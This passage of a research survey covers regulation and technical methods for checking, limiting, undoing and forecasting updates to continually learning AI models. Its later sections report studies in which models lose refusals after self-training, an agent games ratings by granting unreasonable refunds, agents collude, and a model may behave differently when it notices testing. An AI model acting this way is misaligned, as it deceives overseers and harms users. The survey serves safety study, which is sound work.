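The agency published its final guidance on December 4, 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

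- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers should also state how often they expect to update the device and what safeguards apply to automatic updates. The final guidance broadened its title from machine learning to all AI-enabled device software (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general.

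Such a plan is close to a declared change envelope, because the manufacturer commits to it before training the update. However, the guidance only makes recommendations, and each manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria for its own device. The guidance sets no general limit on how many decisions may change outside the plan, and no error budget for a long series of updates. Usama and Qadir point out that such plans presuppose evidence that an update stayed within its declared scope, and they know of no earlier method that produces this evidence for language models. Sun and colleagues suggest continual validation as a statistical framework for these plans.

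A leakage certificate would not be enough on its own. With 5% leakage, a device that reads 10,000 scans outside the declared scope could change its decision on 500 of them, and the certificate would not show how many patients were worse off. A medical regulator would probably want a much lower tolerance and a separate test of accuracy.

### What the EU accepts

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

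Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment and technical documentation covered them. CERRE concludes that learning from users could qualify, as long as the system stays within the limits set in its risk assessment.

These obligations have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026, amends the EU AI Act, and the agreement behind it postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. *Article 96* of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was still preparing in June 2026.

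The Act does not define how large a change in behaviour must be to affect compliance. CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool that a company regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether that counts as routine maintenance or a substantial modification depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment, so providers have a reason to write it broadly. They have the same reason to declare a broad envelope, so the envelope's mass has to appear on the certificate.

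The Act also has no clear rule for small changes that add up. CERRE, a think tank, suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one. It also argues that routine updates should stay exempt. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exemption, although CERRE says its research is independent. The periodic review is still a good idea because, like comparing each version with a fixed reference, it can catch small changes that add up.

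An update can also cause problems in a system that nobody modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. A leakage test on the first system would not detect this, because every change could be within the declared scope. The hospital would have to test the connected systems together.

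The choice of release gate can have legal consequences. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate procedure for high-risk systems. A split test that shows a modified high-risk system to real users might therefore count as deploying it. A shadow run should carry less legal risk because users never see the candidate's answers.

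*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) raises a problem that neither set of rules was designed for. If models learn separately from each user, there will be at least as many versions as users, and an audit of the original will become less and less informative about any of them. Collecting enough inputs to test each version also becomes harder. Someone who sends 40 requests a day would need about eight days to supply the 317 inputs for a single update, even if none of the decisions changed. The operator could test each personal version on other people's requests instead, but that would measure its behaviour on traffic it will never receive.

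## Limiting, undoing and repairing updates

A release gate can only accept or reject a finished update. Developers can also restrict training so that no update can break a chosen rule, and they can undo or repair an update that causes problems.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest restriction on updates. The method finds a region of weight settings that are all proven to meet a chosen standard, then confines training to that region. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so it would hold even if an attacker had written the data.

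### Certified regions of weight space

The region is a box in which each weight has a lower and an upper limit. The proof covers every combination of weights within those limits.

Suppose a model has two weights and refuses a request when w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> is above zero. The weights are now 1.0 and 0.4, and the model must keep refusing two test requests. The box lets each weight move by up to 0.25, so w<sub>1</sub> can be between 0.75 and 1.25 and w<sub>2</sub> between 0.15 and 0.65.

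| Test request (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) | Score now | Worst weights in the box | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.40 | (0.75, 0.15) | 1.65 |
| (1, −1) | 0.60 | (0.75, 0.65) | 0.10 |

Both worst scores are above zero, so the model refuses both requests at every setting in the box. If an update would change the weights to (0.9, 1.1), the second request would score −0.2 and the model would comply. Moving w<sub>2</sub> back to its limit of 0.65 would raise the score to 0.25, so the model would refuse.

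The box also excludes many safe settings. A model with weights (2.0, 1.1) would refuse both requests, but training can't use those weights because they lie outside the limits.

For a real network, the method works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a specification, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task, and a set of labelled examples to test it on.
2. They put a box around the current weights.
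3. For each example, the software passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. This gives the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible score for each wrong one.
4. An optimizer enlarges the box, with a penalty if the worst-case error is too high. It maximises the size of the box plus λ × (allowed error − worst-case error), and raises λ for as long as the box breaks the specification.
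5. The software saves several boxes along the way and calculates the accuracy that each one guarantees.
6. Engineers train the model on new material. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left the box back to its nearest limit.

Step 3, called interval bound propagation, takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. If the model has learned several tasks, each task has its own box, and training has to keep the weights where all the boxes overlap.

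The test examples are only a sample of the old task, so the guarantee needs a safety margin. With N examples and an accepted error of β, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For 1,000 examples and a 5% error, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the engineers would have to certify 93.9% accuracy on the sample to guarantee 90% in general. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.2 points. As with a release gate, the final check should use examples that were not used to choose the box.

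Interval bounds become less accurate in deeper networks. Suppose a unit's output lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units in the next layer copy it, and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. Small changes in the early layers of a deep network widen all the later intervals, so those layers may have to stay almost frozen.

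### How well the regions worked

The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified from end to end was tiny, with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns and contained about 1,800 weights, followed by one ordinary layer. It learned to recognise handwritten digits over five tasks, with two digits in each. In the hardest version of the test, it had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. Its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for reducing forgetting, which give no guarantee, although every method became less accurate as tasks were added. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

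For larger models, the researchers certified only the last part. They used ResNet-18, a standard image network, to turn photographs into lists of numbers, froze it after the first task, and updated only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. They did the same with text models from five companies, training a one-layer classifier to detect toxic comments and then updating it on five other hate-speech datasets. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new ones. But the text models themselves never changed, so these results don't show that the method could certify an update to a language model.

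A large box can also be useless if it lets the wrong weights change. In one digit experiment, a network whose weights were kept inside the box averaged only 20% accuracy on the second task. The researchers then used a little data from that task to find the weights that mattered most for it, and froze the other 82.5%. Average accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. Companies that retrain on user traffic could probably do something similar, since this week's requests are a fair guide to next week's.

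### SafeAdapt and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the situations a model meets depend on its own actions, so a test set collected from the old model may miss situations that only the updated model gets into. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) solves this by listing every situation in which at least one action is unsafe. Its main test is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes. In this game, an action is unsafe if it could take the agent straight into a hole.

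The certified box has to keep the total probability of safe actions above

M / (1 + M)

in every listed situation, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of them. If M is 2, the limit is two-thirds. The unsafe actions then share less than one-third, while at least one of the two safe actions has more than one-third. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore take a safe one.

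Below this limit, the total can be misleading. If the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent picks a safe action. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent now picks the unsafe action.

The researchers trained agents on one map and then on a second map with holes in different places. On a four-by-four grid, the averages over ten runs were as follows:

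| Method used on the second map | Safe choices in risky squares of the old map | Safe trips across the old map | Trips that reached the goal on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary training changed the agent's choice in only about one in eight risky squares, but that was enough to ruin nine out of ten trips. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt still kept the agent perfectly safe on the old map, but the box had begun to limit what the agent could learn. The agent reached the new goal in only 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other methods.

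Anisimov and colleagues prove safety only on the old map. Their proof doesn't limit how often the agent falls into holes while training on the new map. They also don't prove that the box contains any setting that reaches the goal. The proof assumes a finite list of situations, a correct label for every unsafe action, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. Composer meets none of these conditions, because nobody can list all the requests it may receive or label every unsafe reply in advance, and language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

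Both methods guarantee only what the specification covers. A box certified for accuracy in mathematics could contain weights that make the model flatter users, so certifying GPT-4o might not have prevented its flattery. I expect certified regions to be useful first for small components with a narrow task, such as a classifier that decides which requests to block.

### Learning inside the cells of a 4-bit model

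*In-Cell Learning* also confines training to a box, but does so to keep the released file recoverable. It proves nothing about the updated model's behaviour.

Many developers publish their models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes and each small block of weights with a shared scale. The code and the scale together give the weight's value. The range of weights that round to the same value is called a cell. The method adds new knowledge by changing each weight only within its cell, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly.

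Suppose a released weight is 0.24 and the neighbouring values are 0.16 and 0.34. Anything between the two midpoints, 0.20 and 0.29, rounds to 0.24. The nearer edge is 0.04 away, and this distance is called the room. The updated weight is

released weight + room × tanh(z),

where training adjusts z, and tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. If tanh(z) is 0.5, the weight becomes 0.24 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.26. Whatever the training does, the weight can't leave its cell. (The real method also keeps a margin of 1% at each edge.)

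A second update starts from 0.26, and the room is now the distance to the nearer edge from there:

| | Weight | Distance to 0.20 | Distance to 0.29 | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| After update 1 | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| After update 2, again with tanh(z) = 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

An update that moves a weight back towards the middle of its cell increases the room, but on average the room shrinks.

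The values of z come from two thin matrices, as in LoRA. For models with 27 to 31 billion weights, the matrices take up 0.1–0.4 GB. They ship as a separate file next to the unchanged release, so the operator can get the released model back by deleting that file.

The cells can hold many facts. On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method taught the models 83–99% of a collection of real facts. With it, they also answered 78–88% of a set of questions about obscure subjects that the released versions had got wrong. On invented facts, the same training reached 58.9% recall when confined to the cells and 59.3% when unrestricted. The restriction therefore seems to do little harm to learning, although with only three pairs of runs, it could have reduced recall by as much as five points.

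The training loss was a poor guide to what the model had learned. When researchers taught a model about eight Python libraries, one at a time, the loss fell normally throughout, but accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on the libraries the model knew little about and by only 2.7 on the one it already knew best.

The researchers check the file after every update by rounding each weight and comparing the result with the released code. The check is useful even though the formula seems to rule out failure. On an 8-billion-weight model, 37,443 weights had left their cells after one update because a 16-bit format was too coarse to store positions in the smallest cells. Freezing about 272,000 weights fixed this. In two long series of updates on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update, probably because of rounding.

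The researchers stress that validation of the released file does not transfer to the updated model, because the update is meant to change the model's behavior. The operator can always return to the released file, but that doesn't show that the current model is safe. In one case, training had already gone badly wrong before the researchers moved the weights back into their cells. The model's perplexity was then about 2 million, compared with about 12 for the release, so it could no longer predict text. Even so, every weight was inside its cell, and rounding would have restored the released file exactly.

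An operator therefore has to run the same release tests on each in-cell update as on any other update. The advantage of in-cell updates is that a failed one is easy to remove and devices in the field can keep the same large file.

### What a series of in-cell updates does to the model

The main problems appear with successive updates. The researchers taught a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model six sets of 500 invented facts, one set at a time. In a second series, they added rehearsal, drawing half of each task's training material from the earlier tasks.

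| | Without rehearsal | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its original recall that the first task kept to the end | 19.3% | 84.8% |
| Recall of the first set of facts when new | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Recall of the sixth set when new | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Average recall of all 3,000 facts at the end | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Rehearsal greatly reduced forgetting but did not slow the decline in the model's ability to learn. Even with rehearsal, the model ended with about half the 61.2% recall it reached when it learned all 3,000 facts at once. All the sets used the same kinds of sentences about different people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the subject changes.

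The shrinking room is part of the explanation. In four comparable series, each update left 78–85% of the room that the previous one had left. In one of them, the first task reached 50.9% recall, and each later task learned about 82.5% as much as the one before. If that continued forever, the total would approach

0.509 / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 2.9 complete sets,

or about 1,450 facts, even if the model forgot none of them. It would learn 90% of that total in the first 12 updates, which a five-hour cycle would complete in two and a half days.

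The limited room for each weight explains only part of the lost learning ability. In another version of the method, where each weight can always use its whole cell, the model recalled 27.1% of the newest facts after six tasks instead of 18.2%. That recovered only about a quarter of the lost ability. Something else also makes the model learn less, perhaps the same loss of plasticity that affects ordinary training.

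The operator can restore the room by rounding the current weights to a new 4-bit file. This file is a new release, so the old approvals don't apply to it. In full six-task cycles with rehearsal and a new file after every second task, each rounding changed between 21% and 35% of the codes. At the end of two such cycles on an 8-billion-weight model, recall on every earlier task was at least 92.8% of its original level. Recall of new facts still fell from 76% to 38% in one cycle and from 82% to 45% in the other.

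The updates also reduced the model's general ability. Rounding to a new file lowered the average score on four reasoning benchmarks by only about 0.8 points each time. Writing the facts did more damage. Over a whole cycle, scores on three of the benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The score on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible ending to a short description, fell by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them after the first task. That would be a large loss to accept for a few thousand facts, which an ordinary database could hold without changing the model.

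### Undoing one update in a series

If engineers discover after update 7 that update 3 did harm, they can subtract the weight changes that update 3 made. The result will usually differ from the model they would have had without update 3, because updates 4 to 7 started from weights that already included those changes.

Suppose, for example, that a single weight starts at 4 and each update moves it halfway to a target. The target is 10 for update 3 and 4 for all the others, so updates 1 and 2 leave the weight at 4.

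| Update | Change | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.00 | 7.00 |
| 4 | −1.50 | 5.50 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 4.75 |
| 6 | −0.38 | 4.38 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 4.19 |

Without update 3, the weight would have stayed at 4. The later updates have already removed most of its effect, so subtracting 3 now would move the weight from 4.19 to 1.19, much further from 4. In other cases, later updates may have built on the faulty one, so removing it could break something that works.

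The engineers could instead restore the checkpoint from before update 3. This is quick and exact, but it also removes everything the model learned in updates 4 to 7. If they have kept the data and settings, they could then rerun those four updates. With a fixed set of training documents, this gives the model that would have existed without update 3.

With reinforcement learning, even a rerun isn't enough, because the conversations used for updates 4 to 7 were with models that included update 3. Cursor would have to deploy the restored version and collect new data. It should discard any conversations with the faulty versions that it hasn't yet used for training, since they could bring the fault back. The engineers should also restore the old checkpoint's probes and thresholds, because the newer ones may not suit it.

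Adapters are easier to remove, but only under certain conditions:

- If the operator keeps an adapter separate from the base model, unloading it restores the base model exactly.
- If two adapters were trained separately on the same base model and then added together, removing one leaves exactly the base model plus the other. Neither depended on the other during training, so the result is the same as if the removed one had never existed.
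- If the second adapter was trained with the first already in place, removing the first has the same problem as subtracting update 3. The second may have learned to compensate for it.
- If the operator merged the adapter into the stored weights, subtracting it may not restore them exactly because of rounding.

Subtracting an update may not restore every weight exactly, because the computer rounds the results. For example, in a format that keeps two significant digits, adding 0.04 to a weight of 0.99 gives 1.03, which the computer stores as 1.0. Subtracting 0.04 then gives 0.96 instead of 0.99. Most weights would return to their old values, but an operator who needs to restore all of them should keep the original file.

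Removing all in-cell updates at once restores the released weights, but each update in a series builds on the one before, so removing one from the middle doesn't cleanly undo it. The researchers also describe a way for several writers to share a model, by reserving a fraction of every cell for each writer. This leaves each writer less room, but their updates all start from the released weights, so the operator can remove any one writer's update without affecting the others. The method suits separate customers or subjects better than a product that learns from one continuous stream of users.

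### Repairing a model by editing its weights

If engineers understand a fault well enough, they may be able to correct the weights directly. For example, GPT-6 Astra repaired a small language model that kept repeating itself when it answered mathematics questions, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The small model had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Astra found a direction in the activations that encouraged the repetition, traced it to layers 15 and 19, and weakened it there.

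The share of mathematics answers that ran into the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The model's score on a standard test of instruction following also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, presumably because repetition had been interfering there too. On a Gemma model that rarely repeated itself, Astra raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This suggests that Astra had reduced the first model's repetition without teaching it any mathematics.

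*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) tested the same idea on simulated robots. The main model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, has 3.6 billion weights and turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It could turn on a stove when the instruction used the usual words, but it picked up a plate when the instruction was "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

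Astra could read the weights, do calculations with them and request up to 50 batches of simulated trials, but it could not train the model. It found that the model had linked some words to the wrong task. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table, where every row is a list of numbers that represents one token. Astra moved the rows for words such as "cooker" towards the rows for words the robot understood, such as "stove":

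new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × target row,

with α between 0.5 and 1. When a word had several possible meanings, the target was an average of several rows. The most successful edit changed 65 of 257,152 rows, less than 0.004% of the model's weights.

The researchers tested each edit on 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen. Three separate sessions all improved the robot:

| Session | Rows edited | Success before | Success after | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
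|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 86.3% | 89.4% | 32 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 18 | 5 |
| C | 65 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 48 | 4 |

In session C, 335 of the instructions contained an edited token, and success on these rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. None of the other 430 outcomes changed, because the model reads an edited row of the table only when its token appears in the instruction. An engineer can therefore state the edit's scope exactly, which is rare for a change to a neural network. The edit can still do harm within that scope, because the word's new meaning applies in every sentence, and a meaning that helps in a kitchen task may be misleading somewhere else.

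Moving the same rows by the same distances in random directions didn't help (85.2% success), so the improvement depended on Astra's choice of target words. Replacing each row completely with its target did nearly as well as Astra's partial moves (90.5%), and the difference could be due to chance, so most of Astra's contribution was the diagnosis. The study didn't compare the edits with a list of synonyms written by a person, or with rewording the instruction before the robot sees it, which might be easier and wouldn't change the model.

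All the other faults were much harder to fix. In 13 sessions, Astra worked on problems such as recovering from a failed grasp, finding objects in new positions, and coping with a different camera angle. It withdrew its edit or made none in 12 of these sessions. The one edit it kept raised success from 48.0% to 48.7%, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a better edit may exist that Astra didn't find in its limited number of trials.

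In one of the recovery sessions, 141 of 178 failed attempts included at least six switches between opening and closing the gripper. Astra found that switching was no more frequent per step in failed attempts than in successful ones. Failed attempts had more switches because they lasted longer, so the high count was not evidence that switching caused the failures. Another edit made the robot reopen its gripper more often after grasping nothing, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352.

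Astra withdrew edits it couldn't support, which is encouraging, but withdrawing an edit doesn't remove it. In two sessions, the withdrawn weights stayed on disk because nothing ran the final clean-up. The serving software should therefore use its list of approved weights, rather than the editor's report, to determine which version to run.

The robot study tested each edit alone, so it doesn't show what happens when repairs accumulate. Edits to two different words can affect each other only when both words appear in the same instruction. Edits to deeper layers are riskier because nearly every input passes through those layers, and each new edit has to work with all the earlier ones.

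The four-task series of in-cell updates gives some idea of the damage, although those changes came from training rather than from an editor. On LAMBADA, a collection of story passages that the training didn't use, perplexity rose from 28.7 to 39.4 after the first update and to 43.6 after the fourth. On Wikipedia text it rose only from about 11.4 to 11.6, because the updates had included practice on similar text. An operator who makes repeated repairs should therefore test general ability on material that none of the repairs used.

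## Testing where continued learning may lead

An operator can check every update, reject the bad ones and repair the rest, and still not know what the model will be like after 500 more updates. Comparing each version with a fixed reference catches accumulated changes but doesn't predict the next ones.

Where continued learning leads depends partly on the model itself, since each version influences the conversations that later updates learn from. If every user teaches a separate copy, there are also as many models to test as users. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after each step of such learning.

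Even when approving a single update, a gate can miss an important side effect. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple game in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. After either of two updates, the agent reaches the destination with the same score and number of moves, but after one of them it displaces the sushi. A gate that checks only the score and number of moves must accept both updates or reject both, whatever its threshold.

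DoppelVet searches for a second update that the gate can't distinguish from the proposed one but that behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same state and asks a language model whether the proposed one is riskier. In games small enough to replay exactly, the share of runs in which safety got worse over ten generations of self-updating fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. Vetting individual updates better can therefore prevent a lot of drift, at least in games this small. But these updates were short programs rather than weight changes, and a product like Composer would go through ten generations in about two days.

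### Simulated deployments and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the whole path that a learning system takes. They describe its behaviour at any moment as a profile of capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or flatter). Evaluators would try to find out which profiles the system can reach and how likely each one is, and to forecast where a particular copy is heading. The procedure has four parts:

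1. Copies of the system go through long simulated deployments with learning switched on. Their inputs come from a script, from simulated users who react to the replies, or from the system's own choices.
2. The copies receive feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or their own reflection, and learn from it as they would in the product.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off and measure each copy's profile.
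4. The evaluators use the records to train a monitor. It takes a copy's current state and its next inputs, and predicts a later measurement together with its uncertainty.

The monitor is an ordinary prediction model and doesn't have to explain the weights. For learning within one conversation, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicted a language model's behaviour as more evidence appeared in its context. They give no such example for weight updates.

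Simulated users who react to the model are important because a fixed script leaves out the model's effect on its own training data. Such users are hard to simulate well, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

### A test with 100 copies

The proposal leaves the numbers open. For a model that learns every five hours, a test could look like this:

| Part | Choice |
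|---|---|
| Ordinary copies | 60, each with different simulated users |
| Attacked copies | 20, with users who try to weaken the model's refusals |
| Near-twins | 20, each repeating an ordinary copy's run with one early message changed |
| Control | The original model with learning switched off |
| Schedule | 340 updates per copy, the equivalent of ten weeks |
| Measurements | Every 10 updates: 400 dangerous requests, 300 coding tasks and 300 false claims that the model should correct |
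| Failure | A refusal rate below 90%, confirmed on 400 fresh requests |
| Stopping rule | Stop a copy when it fails and save its checkpoint and logs; stop the others after update 340 |

The system passes if none of the 60 ordinary copies fails. As in a release test with a fixed number of inputs, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Allowing one failure would require 93 ordinary copies, and the evaluators would have to choose that rule in advance. The attacked copies show how much effort it takes to cause a failure, and the near-twins show how much difference one message can make.

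*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated weight updates to a self-driving planner, has several features worth adopting. It scores the updates against the starting checkpoint and counts the cases that got worse. It also reports the worst stage, because a copy of the planner can become dangerous halfway through and then recover. Finally, it repeats the training with another random seed to separate the effects of update order from chance.

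To test forecasting, the evaluators could train a monitor on 40 of the ordinary copies and have it predict the refusal rates of the other 20, 100 updates ahead. The monitor would be useful only if its predictions were more accurate than assuming the rates won't change.

The main problem with this test is that it needs 34,000 updates, as many as the real product makes in 19 years, which is probably too many to run on a model like Composer. The test would be more practical for small personal adapters. A company could also test a smaller model from the same family, but that model might drift differently.

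### Sensitivity to small differences

A forecast is useful only if small errors in its starting information stay small. Take a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more.

| Step | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

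The rule is simple and involves no chance, but the gap between the two copies doubles at each step, and after eight steps it is about as large as the whole range. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend a reliable forecast by only ten steps, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about a thousand. Mathematicians call this behavior chaos. Pacchiardi and colleagues think weight updates could behave similarly, and point out that adding randomness to a system doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

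Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive real training is to small changes in the weights. They copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other sources of randomness removed. They then mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions. If a mixture had a higher loss than the two networks, the copies had reached different solutions.

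In a small image network, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause this. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Pretrained networks were far more stable still, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in the doubling example.

This is encouraging, because a product starts from a heavily trained model. However, on two of five language tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the most pretraining was the least stable. The twins also always received identical data. In a product, one different reply can lead to a different conversation and so to different training data, which could make copies diverge much faster.

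### Several stable end states

A system can also be easy to forecast from any one starting point and still have more than one place to end up. Suppose a model writes three replies to every request and trains itself on the style that most of them share. If a share s of its replies are flattering, the chance that at least two out of three are flattering is

new s = 3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³.

If each update brings the model exactly to this new share, two copies that start at 45% and 55% develop as follows:

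| Updates | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 7 | 2% | 98% |

Both end states are stable, so a copy that has reached 98% returns there after a small disturbance. They are attractors, states that a system moves towards from a region of starting points. If every copy in a simulation started below 50%, the flattery would disappear each time and the simulation would never show the other outcome.

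A single run can reveal a second end state, but harmless runs can't rule one out, however many there are. The same is true of chaos, which one diverging pair of copies is enough to show. An attacker makes the problem worse, because they can push the first copy just past 50% and leave, and further updates will carry it to the other end state.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tipping among eight AI agents that could see each other's past choices and rewards. If enough agents colluded in a round, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. The researchers also trained some agents not to collude. With a threshold of four, this training reduced collusion from 76.8%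 to as little as 35.7%, but collusion then rose again.

The game lasted only three rounds, too few to show that either outcome was stable. The researchers also changed the threshold rather than the agents' starting behaviour. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can drift in opposite directions depending on whether their first attempts succeed.

### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

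Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common or severe these obstacles are in practice. They want evaluators to start with today's systems, which learn in their context and in stored notes. They want developers to use the results to choose learning methods that are easier to test. They suggest four directions.

The first is a contractive update rule, which brings copies closer together. Suppose a weight is 4 in one copy and 5 in another, and each update moves it halfway to the same target in both. The gap halves with each update and is below 0.001 after ten. But the influence of an old lesson fades at the same rate, so a strongly contractive system may have trouble retaining what it learns.

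Developers can also choose how to reward the system's exploration. Rewarding novelty makes the system visit more states, which helps evaluators find hidden ones, but it also makes the system more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding the system for avoiding surprises has the opposite effects, and the system may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

The other two directions limit learning. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than a monitor can reliably forecast, and a circuit breaker pauses or reverses learning when the forecasts begin to fail. These look the most practical because they work with any update rule and mainly need saved checkpoints, which an operator should have anyway. All four directions are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect regulation will be needed for developers who ignore them.

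Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple end states. They accept that this is possible but say only experiments can settle it, which is fair, though it means the whole approach might fail. Another objection is that users already build agents that no developer could test in advance. The researchers see their tests as part of the solution, because those agents often learn too.

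Filters that block harmful outputs remain useful, but a filter designed for the released model may miss new abilities or detect them too late. Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become. Those tests don't use information about what a deployed copy has experienced. Researchers in traditional online learning test a system on everything after each step, which works for a few well-defined tasks but not for a general assistant with a different copy for each user.

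### Experiments on behavioural drift

The best evidence on changing weights comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had two 7-billion-weight Qwen models write their own coding problems and train on them for 200 steps, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In one model of this kind, further safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

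One of the two models tracked over time was a base model, which had not yet had chat training, so this is weaker evidence about a finished product. But the researchers also tested an agent that had learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites, as it had before.

Learning through stored notes can be just as harmful. A coding agent based on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model summarised strategies from its own work on software problems over three rounds. Adding these notes to its context cut its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%.

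Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, another agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then fell sharply. Shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers measured safety with only ten test questions, but a monitor trained on the first 50 rounds would have had little evidence from which to predict the drop.

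Han and colleagues showed that experience with easy tasks can worsen performance on hard ones. Their agents could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points either way, so agents scored higher if they solved it without the tool. One model with 4 billion weights, trained to use the tool, went through five rounds of experience with easy problems. Its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Its weights didn't change during these rounds, because the experience was all in its context.

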